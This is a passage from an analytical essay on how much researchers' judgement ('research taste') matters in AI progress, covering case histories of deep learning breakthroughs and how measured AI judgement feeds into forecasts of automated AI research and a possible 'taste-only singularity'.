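3. The laboratory also tests a random sample of the ideas that researchers rejected. Otherwise it would never find out which good ideas they missed.
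4. Other people run the experiments, with enough seeds to measure the noise, so that forecasters can't work harder on the ideas they favoured.
5. Failed and abandoned experiments stay in the record.

Such a record would require hundreds of ideas. A researcher with a foresight correlation of 0.3 would need to predict about 85 results to have a good chance of showing that the predictions were better than guesses. Distinguishing a researcher with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.3 would take about 275 predictions from each, if they judged separate sets of ideas. A group that tests 200 ideas a year would have enough in under a year and a half.

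The laboratory would then have to check the ranking on new ideas, because if 20 people guessed at random on 85 ideas, the best of them would probably still have an r of about 0.2. Only real skill would keep the same people near the top on the new ideas.

Forecasters have shown this kind of persistence in geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, who found that "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting, stayed accurate over several years. Those forecasters answered many questions with clear outcomes, which made it possible to detect skill. But predicting elections and wars differs from predicting experiments, so the same people might not be good at choosing research ideas.

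Existing AI forecasts have only some of the features such a record needs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asks experts about broad matters such as the pace of progress and the adoption of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks survey forecasts of how far the whole field would advance in a year. Neither covers the choice between experiments. Baig and colleagues studied that kind of choice, but compared researchers' judgements with each other's instead of with results. *TasteVal* comes closest because it checked numerical predictions against actual scores, but AI models made those predictions. A laboratory could ask its own researchers to make the same kind of predictions.

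This method would work much better for experiments than for the choice of a research problem. Someone who takes on ten major problems in a career has too few attempts to show good judgement, like the 1,000 researchers with ten attempts each, because even a much better judge may have no hits. Laboratories could pool many people's choices to find out whether anyone can predict which problems will be fruitful, but they would have to wait years for the results.

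## How past breakthroughs in deep learning were chosen

Nobody kept dated predictions of this kind while inventing the methods behind today's AI, so the evidence comes from the original papers, interviews with the people involved and a few analyses written beforehand. For each breakthrough, we can ask what the inventors expected, how many alternatives they tried, whether their first explanation is still accepted and whether anyone else had the same idea independently.

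### Branwen's argument about papers

Branwen thinks papers are a poor record of how ideas arose, and calls this a "systematic falsification" of their origins. Besides residual networks, his examples include AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says DeepMind arrived at it partly by tuning settings automatically, and noticed that the program got better as it relied less on tree search (working through possible sequences of moves). Only a laboratory with enough compute to train many versions could have noticed this.

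In 2018, Yutian Chen and colleagues at DeepMind reported that automatic tuning before the 2016 match with Lee Sedol had raised the win rate of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%. Outsiders therefore had to wait more than two years after the match to learn how much tuning had contributed. This is better evidence for Branwen's general point than his account of AlphaZero is, because AlphaZero still used tree search. The larger changes from AlphaGo were that AlphaZero did not train on human games or play quick simulated games to evaluate positions.

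If Branwen is right about the field as a whole, inventors' first explanations should often turn out to be wrong, and their recollections should include failed attempts that their papers leave out.

### Residual networks

By 2015 researchers had improved image classifiers by adding layers, but beyond a certain depth the networks got worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that an ordinary network with 34 layers misclassified 28.5% of test images, against 27.9% for one with 18. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so memorising them could not explain its higher test error. This was odd, because it could in principle have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass their input along unchanged.

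They solved this by adding each block's input, x, to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x). If a block should leave its input unchanged, training then only has to push F towards zero. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. A combination of several residual networks, some with 152 layers, won the main ImageNet image-recognition contest that year.

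The paper presents the design as a deduction from the puzzle about copied layers. Xiangyu Zhang, its second author, gave a different account in a 2019 profile, Xi'an Jiaotong University's *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*. Zhang had spent months studying GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the 2014 contest, to find out why it did so well with so little computation. Zhang concluded that its 22 layers could learn only because the network also contained a short, direct path. This led to a "fractal" network that kept a short path however deep the rest became. Kaiming He thought it was too complicated and suggested finding a simpler form. Zhang then reasoned that the shortest path determines how easily a network trains and the longest determines what it can do, so the shortest should contain no layers.

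Zhang therefore didn't arrive at the method through the published argument, which is what Branwen would predict. But analysing one successful design for months and then simplifying it isn't blind trial and error either. Zhang was also speaking after the method had become famous, and neither account gives the number of other designs the team tried and abandoned.

Kaiming He and colleagues did not establish why their very deep ordinary networks did badly. They thought vanishing gradients, in which the signal that corrects the early layers fades away, were an unlikely cause because these networks had healthy gradients. They guessed that such networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason for future work.

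A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, offered an explanation. If every shortcut passes its input unchanged, the signal at a late layer is the signal at an early layer plus whatever the blocks in between have added:

x_L = x_l + F_l + F_(l+1) + ... + F_(L−1)

If each shortcut halved the signal, 54 blocks would divide it by 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. The researchers tested several kinds of shortcut on a 110-layer network and took the median of five runs.

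| What the shortcut does to its input | Test error |
|---|---|
| Passes it unchanged | 6.61% |
| Applies a learned gate to the shortcut alone | 6.91% at best |
| Applies linked gates to the shortcut and the block | 8.70% at best |
| Multiplies it by learned weights | 12.22% |
| Halves it, and halves the block's output too | 12.35% |
| Randomly drops half of it | Over 20% |

The original choice was the best of these, but the inventors did not know that when they made it. In the first paper, shortcuts with learned weights did slightly better on the 34-layer network, with an error of 24.2% against 25.0% for the plain version. A search that kept whatever scored best would have chosen them, though they do badly at 110 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues preferred the plain version because it was simpler and used less memory, and their preference turned out well partly for reasons they had not foreseen.

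Researchers still have several explanations for why residual networks work. For example, *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposed that successive layers refine the same estimate instead of each building new features.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) came close to the residual network seven months before it appeared. In *Highway Networks*, they trained networks with hundreds of layers, using shortcuts with learned gates. The survey *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024) describes a residual network as a highway network with every gate open, but adds that a highway network would have difficulty reaching that state because each gate has its own learned settings.

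Branwen says that researchers published residual networks in 1988, when computers were too small for the idea to matter. But according to the encyclopedia article *Residual neural network*, the 1988 shortcuts multiplied their input by weights that started at random values. The tests on 110 layers suggest that such shortcuts might have failed in a very deep network, even with modern computers. Residual networks needed more compute, but someone may also have had to find the simpler version of the shortcut.

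### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network so that, across a small batch of examples, they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network can then learn to stretch or shift them again. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that the inputs to later layers keep changing as the early layers learn, which they called internal covariate shift. They expected rescaling to speed up training by making those inputs more stable.

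The abstract of the batch normalization paper, reprinted in ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), reports that the method matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps. According to a retrospective talk by Ioffe, summarised in the blog post *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), training Google's Inception network had taken 30 days. Batch normalization cut this to 15, and the higher learning rates it made possible cut it to three. The larger speedup, a factor of five, therefore came only after the team had also retuned the learning rate.

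Ioffe and Szegedy write that they first calculated the rescaling separately from the training step, but some of the network's parameters grew without limit while the loss stayed the same. They also considered removing the correlations between a layer's inputs, but judged that this would take too much computation.

Their explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, has held up less well than the method. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random shifts after the normalization, which made the inputs less stable than in an ordinary network, but training was still fast. They also measured internal covariate shift and found that batch normalization often increased it. They suggested instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that training can safely take larger steps. Ioffe's own talk had the subtitle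 "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", and IEEE's *Batch normalization* now describes the original account as contested.

Still, Ioffe and Szegedy had expected the method to help, and they were right. Researchers had long known that rescaling the input data helps a network learn, so it was sensible to expect, by analogy, that rescaling the values in its inner layers would help too. So even when researchers explain a success wrongly, that is not good evidence that they were lucky.

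### The transformer

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, began in 2014 as an addition to translation networks. It lets a network use any word of the source sentence while producing the translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern in Montreal, proposed it to Kyunghyun Cho. In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho recalls sensing at once that it would work. He may be right, but interviewers rarely ask about ideas that felt just as promising and failed.

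Translation networks at that time were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word after another. Around 2014, Jakob Uszkoreit, a researcher at Google, began to argue that attention could replace recurrence completely. He expected that each word could then draw directly on any other, and that training would be faster because chips could process all the words at once. His father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted it. So did Mat Kelcey, a colleague who told one of the team that it might not work and now calls this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life.

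Uszkoreit and some colleagues published a promising result on short texts in 2016. The others then left to use the method in Google's products, and Uszkoreit had to find new collaborators. The new group's first full translation system was about as good as the best recurrent ones. Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing a conversation in a corridor and wrote his own version of the code, which did much better.

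The transformer team then spent weeks adding, removing and replacing parts to see which helped. Aidan Gomez, an intern on the project, says the model's components came from very fast trial and error. In one case, the model's strange behaviour turned out to be caused by a bug in masking, the step that hides words the model is supposed to predict.

Judgement therefore seems to have guided the choice of direction much more than the choice of components. Uszkoreit held a definite expectation for about three years, although people who knew the field disagreed, and he gave his reasons in advance. Nobody seems to have had similar foresight about the components. Without Shazeer's code, the team might have stopped at a system that only matched the old ones, and Uszkoreit's idea would then have looked like a reasonable guess that didn't work out.

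The results supported the team's main reason for the design. The larger model set a record in English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, using much less computation than earlier systems. The smaller model also beat every earlier system, after only 12 hours of training. The team's reason for choosing one of the components held up less well. The network needs a signal of each word's position, and the team chose a pattern of waves partly because it might help the model handle texts longer than those in training. Later tests found that models using this pattern handled longer texts poorly, and most large language models now use other methods.

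### Two activation functions

Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google found Swish in 2017 through an automated search. Their program built formulas out of simple operations, put each one into a small image classifier and scored it after a short training run. The researchers then tested the best formulas on larger networks and chose this one:

Swish(x) = x × σ(βx)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β is either fixed or learned. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one small network and 0.6 in a larger one.

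The search could find this formula without anyone expecting it to win, but people had already reached it by other routes. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel described the version with β = 1 in 2016, and Stefan Elfwing and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning in early 2017. In this case, a search with very little judgement arrived at the same formula as human reasoning, and then tested it more widely than people had.

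Shazeer's SwiGLU uses Swish in a gated layer, where one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. In the 2020 paper where he credits "divine benevolence", he compared five gated layers with three ungated ones of the same size. After the full training run, the gated layers had losses between 1.633 and 1.663, and the ungated ones between 1.677 and 1.683. If gating made no difference, the chance of the five gated layers having the five lowest losses would be 1 in 56.

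Judgement helped to choose the gated family of functions, but the choice within it was close to arbitrary. Gating had worked before, so Shazeer had some reason to expect gated versions to do well, but much less reason to expect any particular one to win. SwiGLU, which uses the Swish curve, scored 1.636, and GEGLU, which uses a different curve, scored 1.633. Lower is better, but the gap is too small to mean much. Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU. Developers of several large models later chose SwiGLU, but they might have done equally well with GEGLU.

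### The GPT series and the bet on scale

OpenAI's GPT models use the transformer to predict the next word, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were each much larger than the model before. The idea that enough compute would produce intelligent machines was much older. Branwen recalls reading this argument in the mid-2000s in the work of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil and finding it ludicrous, because he thought having a supercomputer would not be enough to produce the right algorithm. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the idea to forecast when such machines would arrive. As Branwen remembers, Legg expected the first generalist systems around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and human-level AI by 2030.

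Measurements followed. Researchers at Baidu showed in 2017 that the errors of neural networks fall in a regular way as training data increases, a result that Branwen thinks should have been the most important of the year. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a similar rule for language models:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute should therefore lower the loss by about 11%. When OpenAI published GPT-3 four months after this prediction appeared, the model's loss was close to the trend, which had continued across another hundredfold increase in compute.

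But it predicted only the loss, and nobody had a formula for what a model with that loss would be able to do. Branwen regarded GPT-3 as the crucial test of scaling and was convinced by a chart showing that larger models learned better from a few examples in their instructions. Others read the same paper and concluded that scaling worked badly, because GPT-3 had not beaten the best specialised systems, so the disagreement was partly about how to interpret the results.

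The researchers who bet on scaling were also partly wrong about how to do it. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. In 2022 DeepMind found that the models of the time were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on, although scaling had worked despite this mistake.

In the same years, OpenAI also put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning as well as language models, including a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The GPT series may therefore reflect OpenAI's skill at expanding projects that showed promise as much as anyone's ability to predict in 2018 which project would succeed.

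### Analyses that came before the method

The LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer, is harder to reconcile with Branwen's argument. Recurrent networks were bad at connecting distant parts of a sequence, and in 1991 Sepp Hochreiter explained why in a student thesis. During training, a correction has to travel back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. The correction stays stable only if that factor is 1. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 increases it to almost 14,000 times its original size.

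Six years later, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which has a memory cell that keeps the factor at 1. Hochreiter had written down the explanation before they had this result, so they can't have invented it afterwards to account for a lucky success.

The analysis identified the right problem, but researchers later had to relax the solution it seemed to require. With a factor of exactly 1, the cell's contents can grow without limit over a long enough sequence. In 1999 Felix Gers and colleagues added a forget gate, which lets the network clear its memory by lowering the factor below 1. Greff and colleagues, among others, later found in tests that this gate was one of the most important parts of the LSTM.

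A second example comes from the team behind residual networks, who had earlier kept failing to train deeper image classifiers. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University, Zhang recognised vanishing gradients as the cause and derived a formula for the network's starting weights that would prevent them. With this formula and a new activation function, the team reduced its ImageNet error to 4.94%, slightly below the estimated 5.1% for a person. The formula is still in common use. Yet Zhang was unhappy with the result and said it owed more to tuning and combining many models than to the new methods.

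Most of these cases began with somebody identifying what limited existing networks. The essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that research on network design should aim to do this. In its account, the most important designs removed a bottleneck that had prevented networks from growing, and small gains in loss were often a by-product. Residual connections, for example, stopped signals from vanishing or exploding as they passed through many layers.

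A correct diagnosis rules out most of the possible experiments, even though it doesn't show which solution will work. Uszkoreit's team could limit its trials to networks without recurrence and ignore the many ways to adjust an LSTM. In the selection model, such a diagnosis gives the group a better pool of ideas, so even blind choices from it do fairly well. Researchers also diagnose bottlenecks that turn out not to matter, but few people write about those cases.

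### When several people have the same idea

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

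Machine learning has a very clear example. Some networks draw a random number partway through their calculation, which used to block training, because a correction can't pass backwards through a random draw. The solution is to draw standard noise, ε, separately and then calculate:

z = μ + σ × ε

The network produces the mean, μ, and the spread, σ, and corrections can now reach both. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published this method in December 2013. Danilo Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind published essentially the same method less than a month later. It became the basis of the variational autoencoder, a widely used type of network that generates images and other data.

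Several other advances had close relatives, though few were exact duplicates.

| Advance | Similar work | How similar |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of vanishing gradients (1991) | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (1994) | Much the same conclusion |
| Attention for translation (September 2014) | DeepMind's neural Turing machine (October 2014) | Similar mechanism, different purpose |
| Residual networks (December 2015) | Highway networks (May 2015) | Same kind of shortcut, but with gates |
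| Transformer (June 2017) | Facebook's convolutional translation system (May 2017) | Same aim of avoiding recurrence, different method |
| Swish (October 2017) | Two earlier papers (2016 and 2017) | Same formula when β is 1 |
| GPT (June 2018) | ULMFiT (January 2018) and BERT (October 2018) | Same strategy of training on general text first |

Timing like this suggests that these ideas had come within the field's reach. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that very deep networks had previously failed to learn at all, so nobody could see that extra layers made them worse until better starting weights and batch normalization fixed that failure. Ioffe and Szegedy had published batch normalization only ten months before He's paper.

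Good judgement makes simultaneous discovery more common, because it leads researchers to the same ideas. Suppose that several laboratories each test 200 of the same 2,000 ideas, as in the earlier example. If they choose blindly, each has a 10% chance of testing any particular good idea, and two given laboratories will both find it 1% of the time. A judge with an r of 0.3 puts about 28% of the good ideas on the shortlist, so two laboratories whose judges are this good and make unrelated errors will both find the idea about 8% of the time. More compute can have the same effect, since two laboratories that each tested 560 ideas blindly would both find it just as often.

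The same figures show how a field can depend heavily on its researchers' judgement even though losing any one researcher may make little difference. If one of ten such laboratories closes, there is still a 95% chance that at least one of the other nine will find the idea (1 − 0.72⁹). If the laboratories chose blindly, the chance would be 61%.

Merton thought great scientists mattered even though different people often make the same discovery independently. He found that Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other people, 30 in total, also made independently. Each of these discoveries would probably have happened without Kelvin, but it would have taken many other scientists to make them all. Repeatedly arriving at ideas that others later confirm independently is reasonable evidence of skill, though a scientist who tries more things will also share more discoveries.

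Lists of simultaneous discoveries can also exaggerate how alike the discoveries are. The gated shortcuts in highway networks look almost the same in a table as plain shortcuts, but a 110-layer network made clearly fewer errors with plain shortcuts, which also needed no careful choice of starting values. If nobody at Microsoft had pressed for the simplest version, researchers might have used highway networks for another year or two. That delay would be significant for a laboratory competing with others, even though it is short relative to the history of the field.

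### Bets that did not pay off

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, spent years on capsule networks, which few people use today. He objected to pooling, the step in which ordinary image networks discard the exact positions of what they detect. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that detects an object and records its position and orientation. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported excellent results on handwritten digits, but their network had an error rate of 10.6% on a set of small colour photographs, where residual networks had already got below 7%.

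Hinton had backed neural networks with as much conviction as capsules, for decades, while most of the field ignored them, and he was right. That conviction would look like extraordinary foresight to someone who studied only neural networks, and like stubborn attachment to a favourite idea to someone who studied only capsules. Capsules may not have had a fair trial, though. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in 2019 that existing chips and software ran them very inefficiently, so researchers could not easily test them at a useful size.

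Case histories leave out most such failures. Suppose someone studies ten breakthroughs and finds that eight were backed by confident researchers. If there were also 100 failed projects, and only ten of them had confident backers, then 8 of the 18 projects with confident backers succeeded (44%), compared with 2 of the 92 others (2%), and confidence would be an excellent guide to success. If 80 of the 100 failures had confident backers, the success rate would be 9% in both groups (8 of 88 and 2 of 22), and confidence would not predict success at all, even though the ten case histories would be the same.

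A further difficulty is that opinion of a research choice can change years later. OpenAI's Universe, an early reinforcement learning project, looked like a mistake in 2018 but now looks like a good idea that came several years too early. Released in 2016, it was a collection of games and websites in which an AI agent would learn to use a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI soon dropped it. Branwen says that large reinforcement learning efforts across the field faded after the Dota project because the methods did not carry over to hard problems outside games, and that this made him doubt his own forecasts. Reinforcement learning worked once researchers could start from a language model that had already learned from text, and agents that operate a computer are now ordinary products.

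## What each answer implies for forecasts of AI progress

Anyone who models how AI will speed up AI research has to make an assumption about how much researchers' judgement matters, even if the evidence is thin. If judgement matters a lot, AI systems that acquire it could accelerate research without more chips. If it matters little, companies could hand research over to AI sooner, but the pace would depend on how many experiments they could run.

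### How judgement enters the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model measures progress by effective compute, which is the compute a company uses for training multiplied by its software efficiency, S. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, S doubles. The forecasting model repeats the following loop.

1. The company divides its compute between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders.
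2. Experiment compute and coding labour together determine experiment throughput. Both bring diminishing returns. Compute has an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as much counts for only about 4.5 times as much (10^0.65).
3. Throughput is multiplied by judgement: research effort = judgement × experiment throughput.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency at the rate dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort. The number β captures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.
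5. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which makes the AI systems better at coding and at judgement.

In the model, human judgement follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1 and the earlier figure of 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile. The company's judgement is the average across its researchers, about 1.09. AI systems replace any researcher whose judgement they exceed, so the average rises slowly at first and faster once the systems pass most of the staff. A company that replaced everyone with researchers at the 99.9th percentile would work about 3.4 times as fast (3.7 / 1.09) with the same experiments.

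A simple average may undervalue the best people, because one person with excellent judgement can set the direction for a whole laboratory. The model also assumes that each extra standard deviation of judgement multiplies its value by the same factor, even well beyond the human range. Judgement nine standard deviations above the median would then be worth about 50 times the median (3.7³), but nobody knows whether research ideas that much better exist.

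If we ignore coding labour, research effort is judgement × compute^0.65, so a company that raises its judgement 3.7-fold gets the same benefit as one that increases its experiment compute by a factor of 3.7^(1/0.65), or about 7.5. If coding labour also limits throughput, the same gain in judgement matches a larger increase in compute. For example, if extra compute had an effective exponent of only 0.325, the increase would be about 56-fold.

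*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) revised these estimates after early results from *TasteVal*. Eli Lifland raised the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4 and predicted slightly faster improvement in AI judgement. Each forecaster uses different values.

| Forecaster | Top researcher compared with median | Speed at which AI judgement improves (model's scale) |
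|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 4, previously 3.7 | 2.3, previously 2.1 |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 |

With a ratio of 4, top judgement is worth about 8.4 times the compute instead of 7.5. The last column matters more for long-run forecasts, because AI judgement can keep improving after it passes the best human's.

### When better judgement produces still better judgement

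The AI Futures Project describes a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in AI's research judgement alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. The scenario assumes that AI does all AI research and that the company gets no more chips and no further benefit from faster coding. Better judgement still leads to better software, which improves the next AI system's judgement.

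Whether this happens depends on two rates. The first, m, is the number of times judgement doubles each time effective compute doubles. The second, β, determines how much more research effort the company needs to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. When S doubles, the effort needed rises by a factor of 2^β, while judgement rises by a factor of 2^m. If m > β, judgement improves faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates.

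If β is 0.5 and m is 0.6, for example, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^0.1, so it doubles by the time software is 1,000 times as efficient. If m is 0.4, it halves over the same range. A small disagreement about how quickly AI judgement improves can therefore change the long-run forecast from acceleration to slowdown, although the two paths look similar at the start.

When the AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025, m exceeded β in 38% of simulations with Lifland's values. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In the median case, that was 20% longer, so m was about 80% of β. This was close enough to the threshold, m = β, that a modest revision could move the forecast across it.

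Progress can still be fast below the threshold, because companies keep buying chips. In the median simulation, it took about five years to get from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

### If judgement adds little

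Suppose instead that choosing experiments well is hardly better than choosing them blindly. Every researcher would then have a judgement of about 1, and so would any AI system that can write the code and run the experiments. A company could automate its research as soon as it had automated its coding, without waiting for AI to develop research taste. But m would be zero, so there could be no taste-only singularity, and research effort would depend entirely on throughput.

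The AI Futures Model calculates throughput as follows:

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and L is coding labour raised to a power of about 0.5, because coders working in parallel add less than the same amount of work done in sequence. The weight α sets how much compute matters. Because ρ is slightly negative (−0.155), a shortage of either input limits how much the other adds, and unlimited coding labour raises throughput only to a ceiling.

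That ceiling, the speed-up from infinite coding labour, is one of the most uncertain numbers in the model. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201. Setting α to 0.63 puts the ceiling near 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. If compute and labour both start at 1, adding coders has the following effect.

| Number of equally fast coders, compared with the start | Experiment throughput |
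|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 million times | 6.0 times |
| Unlimited | About 20 times |

Ten times the experiment compute with the original coders would multiply throughput by 2.5, more than 100 times as many coders would. Doubling everyone's judgement would help almost as much as having 100 times as many coders. That increase in coders would multiply throughput by only 1.2 with a ceiling of 2, and by 3.3 with a ceiling of 201.

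With the same settings, the throughput of a company with 100 times less compute would fall by a factor of about eight, a serious slowdown but much less than 100-fold. This roughly fits Noam Brown's guess about such a company.

A company limited by throughput would still make progress as its compute grew. If it tripled its experiment compute every year, throughput would about double (3^0.65 = 2.04), again leaving labour aside. With β = 0.5, its software efficiency could keep quadrupling each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 41% longer than the last. So if judgement adds little, software progress mostly follows hardware, and there would be no explosion inside a fixed set of data centres.

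METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concludes that existing trends would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste. Its model starts from the AI Futures Model but makes deliberately conservative assumptions. At current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Most of its simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The progress it forecasts depends on compute continuing to grow, unlike an explosion driven by judgement.

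### The argument that compute is the bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued against a software-driven explosion in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They said that AI research needs both thinking and compute for experiments, and that each is more useful with more of the other. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would soon run out of compute for their experiments, much as a factory that added workers but no machines would soon stop producing more.

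This argument is hard to test against the historical record because research staff and compute grew together, and nobody has seen one increase enormously while the other stayed fixed. In the reconstruction of algorithmic progress by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain came from scale-dependent changes. A company confined to small experiments would have underestimated or missed those changes, which gives the argument some support.

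However, the argument is weaker if progress depends heavily on judgement. Researchers with better judgement can learn more from the experiments that existing chips can run. AI systems doing research might also design experiments that use less compute, or move to problems that need more thinking and less compute. The exponent of 0.65 and the ceiling on coding labour come largely from human researchers' guesses about how they themselves work, which may be a poor guide to a laboratory run by AI.

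By November 2026, Erdil was working at Google DeepMind. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In this scenario, better AI systems use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data ever more efficiently. To qualify as a singularity, this feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before it died out, and it might deliver ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040.

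Kokotajlo replies that companies are close to automating the whole research process and are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. He expects research to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people need, to disappear fairly quickly. This answers the objection only if faster research can get past the limit on experiments. Judgement is one of the few things that could make that possible at fixed compute.

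Patel's view is closer to Kokotajlo's. In an essay earlier that month, he had argued that the sudden advance of AI in mathematics was about to reach AI development. Mathematics is an encouraging but imperfect example because, as Brown pointed out, mathematicians don't have to wait for training runs. Success in mathematics shows that AI systems can reason and search very well, but it is weaker evidence of how much they could do with a fixed number of training runs.

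Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than one would expect from their median dates. Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both think the situation is serious enough to need a plan.

### Judgement that goes out of date

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between these views. He treats research as exploration and taste as a set of rules of thumb for planning it. People learn these rules by seeing how experiments turn out, or second-hand from textbooks and conversations with experts. On this account, taste has to be learned from experimental results, so a system can't improve it simply by becoming more intelligent.

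Sourbut adds that research taste loses value as the field changes. Rules that worked for last year's networks apply less well to this year's, so researchers need new experiments to keep their judgement as good as it was. Absorbing everything written about machine learning would give an AI system a large, one-time boost. Thinking longer about the next experiment also helps, though he expects the benefit to fall sharply until new results arrive.

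How quickly judgement goes stale matters for a feedback loop, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 units of judgement a year from 1,000 experiments, and 20% of its stock goes stale each year. Gains and losses balance when the stock reaches 10 / 0.2 = 50 units. If the laboratory doubles its experiments, it gains 20 units a year, and the stock rises to 100 if nothing else changes. But more experiments also move the field faster. If 40% of the stock now goes stale each year, it settles at 20 / 0.4 = 50 units again. To raise its judgement permanently, the laboratory would have to learn more from each experiment or find rules that last longer.

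In the AI Futures Model's equations, AI judgement rises with effective compute, regardless of how many experiments have been run recently. If Sourbut is right, m is not fixed and may fall when progress outpaces experiments. A taste-only singularity at fixed compute would then be harder to sustain than the model implies.

Some of the evidence fits his account well. The language model that Wang and colleagues tested chose much better changes once it had records of earlier experiments. But general improvements in AI also seem to improve judgement. In *TasteVal*, newer models used a fixed budget far better than older ones on tasks that none of them had seen, and one model became more efficient as it spent longer thinking. All of these models had learned from a literature that people keep updating, though, so the results can't show how well their judgement would hold up if AI moved the field far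 beyond that literature.

### Putting measured judgement into the model

Before *TasteVal*, forecasters had to estimate how fast AI judgement was improving, mostly from intuition or progress on other skills. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that estimate in the AI Futures Model with the recent trend in their compute multiplier. They took the other values from Kokotajlo's August forecast and ran 10,000 simulations.

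The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability. Kokotajlo's values imply that judgement doubles about every 8 points on this index. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In August, the AI Futures Project assumed that the index rises 15 points a year. At that rate, judgement would double about every 6.4 months and the compute multiplier every 3.7 months.

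| | Kokotajlo's August values | With the *TasteVal* trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of judgement | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 (2030.5) | Late 2028 (2028.9) |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The compute multiplier matches the model's measure of judgement fairly well, because a researcher with a multiplier of 2 makes progress twice as fast on the same chip, which the model would treat as a doubling of judgement. If the exponent on compute is 0.65, a company would need 2.9 times as much compute to double its research effort by adding chips instead.

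Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They have to assume that:

- the trend since December 2025 continues for as long as the forecast runs;
- skills that *TasteVal* doesn't measure, such as choosing a problem, improve just as quickly;
- judgement improves at the same rate in a leading laboratory's large, parallel experiments as it does on one chip with quick, reliable scores;
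- Kokotajlo's other values are right.

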